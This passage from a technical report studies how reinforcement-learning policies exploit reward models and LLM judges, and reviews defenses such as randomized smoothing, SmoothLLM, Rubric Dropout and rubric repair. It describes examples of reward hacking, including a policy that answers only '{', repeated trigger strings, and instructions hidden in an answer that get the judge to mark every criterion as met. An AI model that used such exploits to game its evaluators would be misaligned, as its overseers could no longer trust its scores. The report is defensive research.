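from the original. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The formula works because moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the class probabilities can change. In the worst case, the probability of the top class falls from 0.9 to $\Phi(1.28 - d/\sigma)$. At a distance of 0.64, the top class and the runner-up then each have a probability of one half.

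The program can only estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of copies, so it has to use a cautious estimate. If ten out of ten copies agree, the 95% lower limit for $p_A$ is 0.74, which gives a radius of 0.32 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. If a hundred out of a hundred agree, the limit rises to 0.97 and the radius to 0.94. A large radius therefore requires many evaluator calls, even when every copy gets the same verdict.

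The certificate also guarantees that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If a judge accepts a bad answer and all its noisy copies, the certificate guarantees that the judge will keep accepting the answer after small changes.

Similar bounds exist for models that return a number, as reward models do, instead of a class. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds the average total reward of a game-playing policy under attack, and *CROP* (2021) adds bounds for percentiles such as the median. With Gaussian noise, moving the input by $d$ keeps the median score between the percentiles $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(d/\sigma)$ of the original noisy scores. For a move of 0.25 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, those are the 31st and 69th percentiles. A bound on the mean also requires scores to have a limited range, because one extreme score can move the mean by any amount.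 Most reward models have no such limit, so the median is easier to certify.

### Why text certificates cover only small edits

Replacing one word with another is a jump, and Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words. Certificates for text therefore count changed words. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, build on a method that keeps $s$ randomly chosen words out of $n$ and replaces the rest with similar words. An attacker's $d$ changed words matter most when at least one of them is among the words kept, which happens with probability

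$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

A majority accept-or-reject verdict is certain to hold if the share of altered copies that receive it exceeds $0.5 + \Delta$. Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the replacement words preserve the verdict. The examples here use 1, the most cautious value.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the altered copies of a 100-word answer. If the program keeps ten words in each copy, $\Delta$ is 0.35 for four changed words and 0.42 for five, so the certificate covers up to four changed words. But the program has to replace 90% of the answer to obtain it. If it keeps 60 words, $\Delta$ is 0.6 for one changed word, so the certificate doesn't cover even one.

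A rewritten answer may differ in every word. Then $\Delta$ is 1, and the judge would have to accept more than 150% of the copies, which is impossible. A certificate also protects against small edits to a given text, whereas a policy writes a new answer every time, so there is no original from which to count the changes. Even with a perfect certificate for small edits, the policy could still write a completely different bad answer that the evaluator scores highly.

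### Methods built for chat models

The best-known smoothing methods for language models defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model produce content it would normally refuse. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes one such method, SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of the user's prompt, replaces random characters in each, and runs the chat model on each altered copy. A separate classifier decides which responses are successful jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority classification. By default, it uses ten copies and changes 10% of the characters in each.

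SmoothLLM also has a certificate, but it depends on the assumption that an attack string stops working once some number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by letting a small share of the altered attacks succeed. The assumption suits the long strings of near-random characters that automated jailbreak searches produce. If a 100-character string fails after five changes, and each character has a 10% chance of changing, the string fails in about 98% of copies.

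Exploits of evaluators are often much shorter. In the training run by Huang and colleagues, the model being trained collected rewards for answering with only "{". A single character stays the same in 90% of SmoothLLM's copies, and when it does change, the replacement may be another symbol that the judge also accepts. An exploit can also depend on the answer's meaning. The invented usage policy that won comparisons on Arena-Hard would still be readable with a tenth of its characters replaced.

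Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add noise to the embeddings instead, hoping to preserve more of the meaning. One of the several kinds of noise they tried changes only the length of each embedding vector and keeps its direction, which may carry much of the meaning. The method runs ten noisy copies of the prompt in parallel and chooses each output token by majority vote. It uses voting for only the first 20 tokens, because the opening of a response usually determines whether the model refuses. On two open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, the method generally blocked attacks with less loss of usefulness than SmoothLLM. However, the attack prompts came from an existing public collection, so none were adapted to the defense.

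Much of this also applies to evaluators. Hase and colleagues add noise only to the user's text, not the system's instructions, and a smoothed judge can likewise alter only the answer and leave the question and rubric intact. Combining the results is easier than with a chat model because scores and verdicts need no separate classifier. Adding noise to embeddings requires direct access to the model, so it can't be used with judges available only through a company's API.

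The 20-token shortcut works for a judge that prints its verdict first. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict would produce most of its reasoning, and the verdict, without smoothing. Evaluators also need more precision than a chat model deciding whether to refuse. A request for bomb-making instructions is still recognizable with many typos, but changing 10% of the characters alters a four-digit final answer in about a third of the copies, and a strict judge would be right to reject those copies.

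### How much rewording changes the ranking

Smoothing helps only if the scores of exploits are less stable than the scores of good answers when the text is altered. Tests on reworded text show that reward models' rankings of good answers aren't very stable either.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score. Their 28 changes preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. Deleting one word from the prompt and one from each answer reduced accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Mistyping one letter in 30% of the words changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 6. When Llama-3-70B, a large open model, paraphrased the texts, seven of the reward models lost between 8 and 16 points. One of them,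 Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, fell from 91% to 75%.

Some of the changes show what the models relied on. In the math pairs, the correct solution always had its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one had it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. Adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one reduced its accuracy on code from 93% to 22%.

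These results are encouraging for smoothing in one way, because random alteration could average out a preference that depends on formatting or word choice. But each altered copy is harder for the evaluator to judge, so a program that smooths with paraphrases starts from about 75% accuracy per copy instead of 91%. Averaging can recover some of the loss. If each of five copies ranked a pair correctly with a probability of 76%, independently of the others, a majority vote would be right 91% of the time. If paraphrasing reverses the same pairs every time, however, the vote stays at 76%. Wu and colleagues report results for single transformed versions, so we can't tell from them where a real evaluator falls between those extremes.

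In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a more sensitive measure, because a reward model can still rank a pair correctly after an alteration but be much less confident. They compared the model's probability that the better answer wins before and after each alteration, then divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. On chat questions, replacing key words in the answers with synonyms significantly reduced confidence in 20 of 26 reward models. Translating the answers did so in 22, and expanding them did so in only four.

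Synonym replacement is a common way to smooth text, but these results give reason to doubt that it is harmless. The effect sizes for synonyms were mostly between 0.2 and 0.45, small to moderate by the usual convention. Math and code questions were much more stable than chat and safety questions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) offers similar tests for LLM judges, with paraphrasing, reformatting and changes of length. A developer could use such tests to choose which alteration to smooth with.

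A deliberate search can find worse failures than random changes reveal. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses the reward model's gradients to locate the words that most affect the score. GPT-4o then rewrites those words without changing the meaning, and the process repeats until the reward model prefers the worse answer. A second attack appends a reassuring phrase to the worse answer and a warning to the better one.

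The same paper tests a different repair, which leaves the reward model frozen and adds a learned correction based on its internal activations. On harmlessness questions with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the correction restored 81% of the preferences reversed by added phrases but only 21% of those reversed by rewording. The paper doesn't compare this correction with smoothing, which might work better against rewording than against added phrases, since a random paraphrase would probably disturb carefully chosen wording but keep the meaning of an added phrase.

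### The optimizer maximizes the average

Randomness seems to give the defender an advantage, because the policy can't know how the program will alter an answer. But reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, and the policy doesn't need to predict any single alteration for that. Writing $\pi$ for the policy, the training objective with smoothing is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_T\,[\,r(x, T(y))\,] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,\bar r(x, y)\,]$$

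The right-hand side contains no randomness from the alterations. As long as the method of altering answers stays the same, $\bar r$ is a fixed function with its own errors. The random alterations make individual scores noisier, which can slow training, but over many steps the policy still learns which answers score well on average.

Smoothing can still change which exploit raises the score most. Suppose a fragile exploit adds 5 points but survives only 10% of alterations, while a broad one adds 2 points and survives 95%. After averaging, the fragile exploit adds about 0.5 points and the broad one about 1.9.

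| Exploit | Points without smoothing | Survives | Points with the mean | Points with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Broad | 2 | 95% | 1.9 | 2 |

Without smoothing, the fragile exploit adds the most to the score. With the mean, it keeps 0.5 points and the broad one keeps 1.9, so optimization favors switching to the broad one. This relocates the exploitation, but to an exploit that adds less to the score, which is an improvement if the policy has to give up some true quality to use it. The last column assumes that many copies are available and nothing else changes the score. Under those assumptions, the median removes any exploit that survives less than half the time and leaves the others at full value.

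The switch can make the answers better or worse, depending on the exploits. Exploits that survive alteration tend to lie in the answer's content or overall form, such as excessive length, flattery or a confident false claim. These can also mislead human readers, who would easily notice a string of gibberish.

An optimizer can also make a fragile exploit sturdier by repeating it. Suppose the exploit is a short trigger, one intact copy is enough to gain the 5 points, and each copy independently has a 10% chance of surviving an alteration. An answer that repeats the trigger five times keeps at least one intact copy in 41% of alterations, which adds 2.0 points on average, more than the broad exploit. Ten repetitions add 3.3 points. Paraphrasing may counter this better than character noise, because a paraphrasing model is likely to delete obvious repetitions. With either method, a test on old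 exploits would miss the repeated version, because the policy would write it only after training on the smoothed score.

### Evidence from training

Whether smoothing stops exploitation during training, delays it or moves it elsewhere is an open question. Training a policy on a smoothed score while tracking the gold score would settle this, but no such experiment appears to have been published. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar one with unsmoothed judges. The studies of reward models and judges described above measure fixed answers, and Hase and colleagues tested a chat model on fixed prompts.

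Two experiments come close to it. Zang and colleagues chose ten reward models, five with small and five with large drops in confidence, and used each to train two policies, one normally and the other with altered prompts and with instructions that led it to write in altered styles. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers under instructions to ignore style. The more a reward model's confidence had dropped in the earlier tests, the worse its second policy did against its first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The policy itself produced the altered answers, and the experiment did not average scores. Still, the result suggests that a brittle reward model gives poor guidance on altered text, which is the only kind of text a smoothed evaluator receives.

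Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, borrowed the idea of a certified radius but applied it to the reward model's weights instead of the answer. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features $h$ by a list of weights to get the score. For each answer $j$ in a group, they calculated how far those weights would have to move before the answer's advantage $A_j$ changed sign:

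$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list, and $\Delta_j$ is a distance, unrelated to the probability $\Delta$ in the text certificate. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the degree of caution. An answer whose radius is twice $\epsilon$ keeps half its advantage, and one whose radius is below $\epsilon$ has the sign of its advantage flipped. The reward model's weights never change.

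The researchers compared this with Dr.GRPO, the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat human-written reference answers, according to a gold model.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
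| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On instruction-following, ordinary training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. It helped most where the proxy reward model was weak, and it barely increased the time per step. It still needed a penalty on drifting from the original policy, because the gold score collapsed under both methods when that penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

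The result is relevant to smoothing because answers that are unstable in one sense tend to be unstable in the other. When Ono and colleagues added noise to the reward model's input embeddings, answers with a larger $\Delta_j$ kept the sign of their advantage more often, with a rank correlation of 0.67. So it can help to distrust scores that small disturbances would overturn. SignCert-PO gives such answers less influence on training, whereas smoothing replaces their scores with averages, so the success of one doesn't establish that the other works. Neither would catch an exploit that the reward model scores highly even under small disturbances.

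Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. When it was used for best-of-64 selection and for training on the selected answers, a language model judge preferred the results to those from a conventional reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Here too, consistency came with a loss of accuracy, which fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on ordinary chat pairs. The preference results suggest that selection may benefit when scores depend less on wording. This is only indirect evidence for smoothing, because retraining can teach a model to handle paraphrases, while smoothing has to use the frozen model's existing scores.

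### Sampling cost and lost accuracy

Scoring ten copies of each answer takes ten evaluator calls, so a training run as small as those of Lyu and colleagues would need 768,000 calls instead of 76,800. Paraphrasing adds another model call for every copy, and the paraphrasing model may be larger than the evaluator. The paraphrasing model also reads the untrusted answer and could follow an instruction hidden in it. Hase and colleagues cite the need to defend such helper models as a reason to avoid them.

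Training may not need all ten copies. Scoring one randomly altered copy of each answer gives, on average, the same result as the mean over many copies, so the policy moves toward nearly the same target. This requires no extra evaluator calls, but the scores are noisier. It doesn't work for the median or a majority vote, which need several copies to have any effect.

Noise in the averaged score does more harm in best-of-N selection, which favors candidates that score high by luck. In the earlier example, the fragile exploit adds 0.5 points on average, but with ten copies there is a 1.3% chance that it survives in four or more and appears to add at least 2 points. If 100 of 1,000 candidates contain the exploit, this will happen to about one of them, and that candidate may win. Rescoring the leading candidates with fresh alterations before choosing among them reduces this risk and takes little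 extra compute.

Lost accuracy matters only when alterations change the ranking of answers. If typos lower every answer's score by half a point, GRPO cancels the drop when it subtracts the group's mean. Alterations do harm when they lower the scores of good answers more than those of bad ones. Changing one digit makes a correct derivation wrong, while changing a letter in a vague answer leaves it just as vague, so character noise in math could train a policy to be vague. A developer could protect numbers, code and the final answer and alter only the surrounding prose, but any exploit in the protected part, such as the lone "{" in place of a final answer, would then reach the evaluator unchanged in every copy.

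## Changing the judge's prompt and rubric from call to call

Smoothing varies the answer that the judge reads. A program can instead vary the judge's instructions, by drawing a different prompt for each call or by counting different rubric criteria at each training step. Both methods try to avoid giving the model a fixed target to exploit. When the same criteria count in the same way throughout a run, a shortcut that satisfies one of them earns a reward every time, so training keeps reinforcing it.

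Rubrics are prone to this because many of their criteria are generic. Language models write most training rubrics, and criteria such as "well-organized" and "uses clear language" recur from prompt to prompt. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on all of those prompts, whatever the answers contain. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies on fixed rubrics and found that answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. On science questions, all of these late answers reached the length limit.

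The judge also makes much the same kinds of mistakes throughout a run. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three judges on their panel rejected, and found that the mix of mistakes barely changed during training. In a third of the cases, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. With a weak judge, mistakes became more frequent during training. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Policies can find a judge's weaknesses fairly quickly. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which policies exploited six of eight biases planted in a rubric judge, after 68 to 478 steps.

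### Rotating the judge's prompt

Prompt rotation draws the judge's prompt at random from several versions. AgentTune, a software library for training and evaluating models that use tools, makes a new draw for every call so that a policy can't fit itself to one fixed prompt (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether changing the judge's prompt and rubric from call to call works during training. The main AgentTune experiments concern contract search and training smaller models, and they don't compare rotated prompts with a fixed one. Lyngkhoi and colleagues recommend their judge mainly for evaluation on held-out tasks, because calling it for every answer would slow training too much. Liu and colleagues, whose policies fooled GPT-4.1, list prompt updating and prompt ensembles among the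 defenses that future work should develop.

Rotation can help only against exploits that depend on the prompt. Judges are sensitive to their prompt template, so some exploits probably do. Suppose a judge accepts an exploit 80% of the time under one of four prompts and 20% of the time under the other three. Rotating evenly among them gives an average acceptance rate of 35%, which cuts the exploit's exposure, as Lyu and colleagues define it, by more than half compared with always using the worst prompt. But if the judge accepts 20% of the policy's ordinary answers, the exploit still has an advantage and can spread. A developer who happened to choose one of the three better prompts would be safer without rotation.

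With GRPO, the program should draw the judge's prompt once for each group of answers. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge grades four under a strict prompt that yields a 6 and four under a lenient prompt that yields an 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so half the answers get an advantage of +1 and half get −1, purely by luck. If all eight share a prompt, every advantage is zero. AgentTune can draw once per group in its relative mode, which grades all the answers in a single call.

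### How Rubric Dropout works

Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, ignores a random part of each rubric at each training step. The name comes from neuron dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units of a network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The method has one setting, the dropout fraction $f$. At each step, the training program does the following for each prompt:

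1. It draws a random mask that drops a fraction $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three.
2. The policy writes a group of answers, 16 in these experiments.
3. The judge marks every criterion for each answer, in one call per answer.
4. The program calculates each reward from the kept criteria alone and passes the rewards to GRPO.

For a rubric with $K$ criteria, the reward for an answer is

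$$\text{reward} = \frac{m_1 w_1 s_1 + \dots + m_K w_K s_K}{m_1 w_1 + \dots + m_K w_K}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not, and $m_k$ is 1 if the mask keeps it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric has six criteria of equal weight and an answer meets the first four. Its full score is 0.67. If the mask keeps criteria 1, 2 and 3, the reward is 1. If it keeps 4, 5 and 6, the reward is 0.33.

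All answers in a group share the same mask because the program computes the random seed from the prompt's identifier and the step number. If the masks differed, two identical answers to the same prompt could get rewards of 1 and 0.33, and training would favor one of them for no reason. Sharing the mask also gives every answer in the group the same denominator, so the denominator cancels in GRPO's advantages.

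The method needs no extra judge calls, and the full-rubric score remains available for monitoring.

### Why dropping criteria mainly adds noise

Dropout treats all criteria alike, so algebraically it has no effect on the average over many steps, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It does affect the variation around that average.

Take one answer in a group. For each criterion, subtract the group's average mark from the answer's mark and multiply by the weight. The result, $a_k$, is the criterion's contribution to the answer's advantage. With a mask, the unnormalized advantage is

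$$u(m) = \sum_k m_k a_k$$

Suppose the mask keeps each criterion independently with probability $1-f$. The average of $m_k$ is then $1-f$ and its variance is $f(1-f)$. Because the draws are independent, the variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(m)] = (1-f)\sum_k a_k, \qquad \text{Var}[u(m)] = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

The sum in the first formula is the advantage under the full rubric, so dropout multiplies every answer's average advantage by the same factor, $1-f$. A common factor doesn't change which answers training favors. The second formula contains squares, so it depends on how the contributions are spread.

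Consider two answers that each have an unnormalized advantage of 1 under the full rubric, with $f = 0.5$.

| Source of the advantage | Average with dropout | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion contributing 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten criteria contributing 0.1 each | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The variance is 0.25 × 1 in the first row and 0.25 × 10 × 0.01 in the second. An answer whose advantage comes from one criterion gets all of that advantage in half the draws and none in the rest, while an answer that is somewhat better on ten criteria gets about half its advantage in nearly every draw. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion shortcuts more than the learning of broad improvements, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

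Unlike this calculation, the real method drops a fixed number of criteria, which makes the draws slightly dependent on one another and usually reduces the noise further for broad improvements. If the ten criteria in the second row were the whole rubric and the program always dropped exactly five, the advantage would be 0.5 every time.

The other departure, which matters more, is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation after the mask is applied. Suppose half the answers in a group use a shortcut that earns one criterion, and the answers are otherwise equal. When the mask keeps that criterion, GRPO scales the advantages to +1 and −1, as it would without dropout. When the mask drops it, all rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. On average, dropout halves the push toward the shortcut. If half the answers instead meet ten extra criteria, nearly every mask keeps some of the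 ten, and the scaled advantages stay at +1 and −1. The division therefore means that dropout can weaken the average push toward a narrow shortcut, as well as make its reward noisier. Most real groups lie between these extremes because their answers differ on several criteria.

Halving the reward for a shortcut can delay its spread, but the shortcut is still rewarded. As with smoothing, the average over all the random draws is a fixed target. Dropout also offers little protection against an exploit that satisfies many criteria at once. For example, an instruction hidden in the answer that gets the judge to mark every criterion as met would count as a broad improvement in this calculation.

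### Measuring the decline with two judges

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria and the science rubrics about 27. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training.

Every 20 steps, the policy also answered a separate set of test questions, and two judges marked its answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token, supplied the gold score. The medical policies answered 1,000 questions from the hard part of HealthBench, with rubrics written by physicians. The science policies answered 368 questions from ResearchQA that did not appear in training, although the training set drew on the same source.

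The researchers tracked the gold score, its gap from the proxy score, and the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepted and the gold judge rejected, which they call overclaim. They also tracked the reward on the full training rubric, to check that dropout wasn't just slowing the policy down. They looked for the two scores moving apart during training and did not give weight to the size of the gap by itself, because a judge that is always too strict by the same amount lowers all its scores equally but can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises.

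Without dropout, the proxy and gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The science policy's gold score declined much more steeply.

| 8B science policy | Gold score at peak | Fall by step 600 | Gold score at step 600 |
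|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 67.5% | 21.5 points | 46.0% |
| 30% dropout | 69.4% | 18.0 points | 51.4% |
| 50% dropout | 69.8% | 16.4 points | 53.4% |

Dropping half the criteria reduced the fall by about a quarter. It left the policy 7.4 points ahead at step 600, of which 2.3 points came from a higher peak and 5.1 from the smaller fall. All three policies peaked near step 200, so dropout slowed the decline but did not delay its start.

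The next table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun.

| Policy and domain | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

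At least one dropout setting beat the undefended policy in every row, but which setting did better varied by row. The dropout policies scored about as well with the training judge, with rewards on the full training rubric within about 1.5 points of the undefended policy's, and more of what they wrote also passed the gold judge. On the 8-billion-parameter science runs, dropping half the criteria reduced overclaim over the same steps from 37.3% to 29.5%.

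The largest gains were on criteria that require specific content. At step 600, the gold judge accepted 56% of the science criteria that asked for a comparison, compared with 42% without dropout. For criteria that asked for an example, dropout raised the rate only from 60% to 63%. On medical questions, it raised the pass rate for taking the patient's context into account from 31% to 44% but hardly changed the rate for communication. One would expect this pattern if dropout had weakened template-like shortcuts, since a template can supply headings but not the right comparison.

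The 600 steps covered about 1.3 passes through the training questions, so most questions came up only once, under a single mask. The medical gold score peaked about halfway through the first pass, so the early benefit can't come from grading the same question against different parts of its rubric. It probably comes from masking generic criteria that recur across questions, since a template that satisfies one of these criteria is then rewarded only on the questions where that criterion is left unmasked.

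### A longer run, a higher dropout rate and reweighting

To test whether dropout only delayed the decline, Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs with no dropout and 50% dropout to two full passes through the data. The dropout policy kept its lead in both domains. It also had a higher gold score at the same level of overclaim, by 0.2 to 2.5 points on medical questions and by an average of 1.6 points on science questions. This suggests a better tradeoff and not only a delay, although each condition was run only once.

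On the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the researchers also tried dropout rates from 20% to 60%. Rates from 20% to 50% gave average late gold scores between 28.5% and 30.1%, compared with 28.2% with no dropout. At 60% the score fell to 27.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to rubrics too short to cover everything that makes an answer good. But the noise in the variance formula is greatest at 50%, where $f(1-f)$ peaks, so the sweep can't distinguish the effect of short rubrics from that of noise.

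Yang and colleagues compared dropout with POW3R, which keeps every criterion but gives more weight to those on which the answers in a group differ, since the policy learns nothing from a criterion that every answer meets. POW3R ended with the lowest gold score of any medical run at this size, 27.0%, and the highest overclaim, 42.2%. This may be because verdicts vary most on the criteria the policy is just learning to exploit, so reweighting speeds up the exploitation. However, the comparison is not quite fair to POW3R. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the method as also balancing the reward across categories of criteria and smoothing the changes in weights over time. The version Yang and colleagues tested did neither, partly because their rubrics had no category labels.

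Random variation between runs is a serious problem for the medical results. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, and its average late gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the undefended policy. The table above contains the better run, which shows the largest medical gain, 3.0 points, while the other run shows no gain. Differences of one or two points, including those in the sweep and the comparison with POW3R, could therefore be luck. The gains of 6 to 7 points on science with the largest policy are harder to attribute to luck, but they also come from single runs.

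### Near-duplicate criteria and Block Dropout

Dropping a criterion has little effect if another one rewards the same thing. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a paper on weighting rubric criteria, gives an example in which an answer about longer opening hours gets credit for the same recommendation under three overlapping criteria. That answer outscores a more informative one that explains both benefits and drawbacks.

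One of the medical rubrics has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of them concern the upper age limit. They require a statement that the injury is uncommon after age 5 and very rare after 7, an explanation of why it becomes less common after 5, and a separate section under a set heading that repeats the first statement.

If a program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, it removes all $r$ copies of a requirement with probability $f^r$. For three copies and $f = 0.5$, that probability is 12.5%, so in 87.5% of draws at least one copy remains and still rewards the shortcut.

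Block Dropout groups similar criteria and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so it removes all three copies in about half the draws. Yang and colleagues form the blocks once, before training. A small language model turns each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program links any two criteria whose lists are similar enough. Linked criteria form a block, and the program splits any block that is too large. At each training step, the program drops blocks in random order until it has removed about the target share of the rubric's weight.

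The researchers reexamined answers to eight science questions to see how much ordinary dropout affects the reward. Independently dropping half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in rewards within a group, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. The researchers estimated that dropping them in blocks would remove about 30%.

Policies trained with Block Dropout had higher late gold scores than those trained with ordinary dropout in all six combinations of size and domain, by 1.5 to 2.2 points on science questions and 0.8 to 2.8 on medical questions. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where each method had two runs. It compares the later runs (25.9% against 23.1%). In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored lower (25.1% against 26.2%). The other five comparisons all favor Block Dropout, which is modest evidence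 that blocks help.

Grouping criteria by their text has two limits. Two criteria with different wording can reward the same template, and blocks based on similar meaning won't put them together. Blocks based on how often the judge's verdicts agree might, but the researchers did not train with them. A block can also contain the main point of the question. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, one block holds the criteria for naming the condition and giving its core age range, and when the program drops that block, the policy isn't penalized for getting them wrong.

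### Repairing the rubric instead

Random dropping leaves every flaw in the rubric and makes its reward less regular. A developer could look for the flaws and fix them before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with several language model agents in a loop called RubricArmor:

1. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task.
2. The judge marks the answer, and the attack continues only if it gets full marks.
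3. A separate quality judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the answer has the claimed defect and that the defect does real harm.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric. The program keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing agent approves.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

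The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, 70.1% with the unrepaired ones, and 74.0% with the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out an actual bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair. The number of criteria hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gains came from better criteria and not from longer lists.

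Policies trained on the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. For example, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, compared with 18.2% when trained on unrepaired rubrics. But the researchers did not track a proxy score against a gold score during training, so their evidence on exploitation is indirect. It is mainly that the gains survive adjustments for length and formatting, two common ways to exploit a judge.

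Repair and dropout address different problems. Repair can add a missing requirement, but under dropout alone a policy still loses no marks for an error that no criterion mentions. However, the repaired rubric again stays the same from call to call, and the attacker may miss flaws that a policy finds through thousands of attempts. *Rubric Armor* calls the two approaches complementary, and a program could easily apply dropout to a repaired rubric. No published experiment appears to have tested the combination.

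A rubric can also change in response to what the policy does. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports and updates the rubrics during training, because criteria written in advance don't adapt to new evidence or behavior. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a good answer that GPT-4.1 wrote beforehand. If the policy's answer seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that sets the reward to zero for any answer that violates it. Otherwise, the judge turns the main difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

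Among the methods Li and colleagues compared, only theirs kept improving the win rate against GPT-4.1's answers through all 300 training steps. However, the same model marks the criteria and checks for exploitation, so an exploit that works on the model in one role may also work in the other. Each repair also comes only after an exploit has appeared, so the policy can switch to another.

### How far to trust the gold score

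The evidence that Rubric Dropout slows the decline depends on the gold judge. A constant bias in that judge would not matter, but a bias that grows as the policy changes could distort the comparison. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers full of headings more and more harshly even when their content was sound, it would exaggerate both the decline without dropout and the benefit of dropout. The gains are concentrated on content-heavy criteria, which makes this less likely. The gold judge could also err in the opposite direction, since the policies that Liu and colleagues trained learned to get undeservedly high scores from their gold judge.

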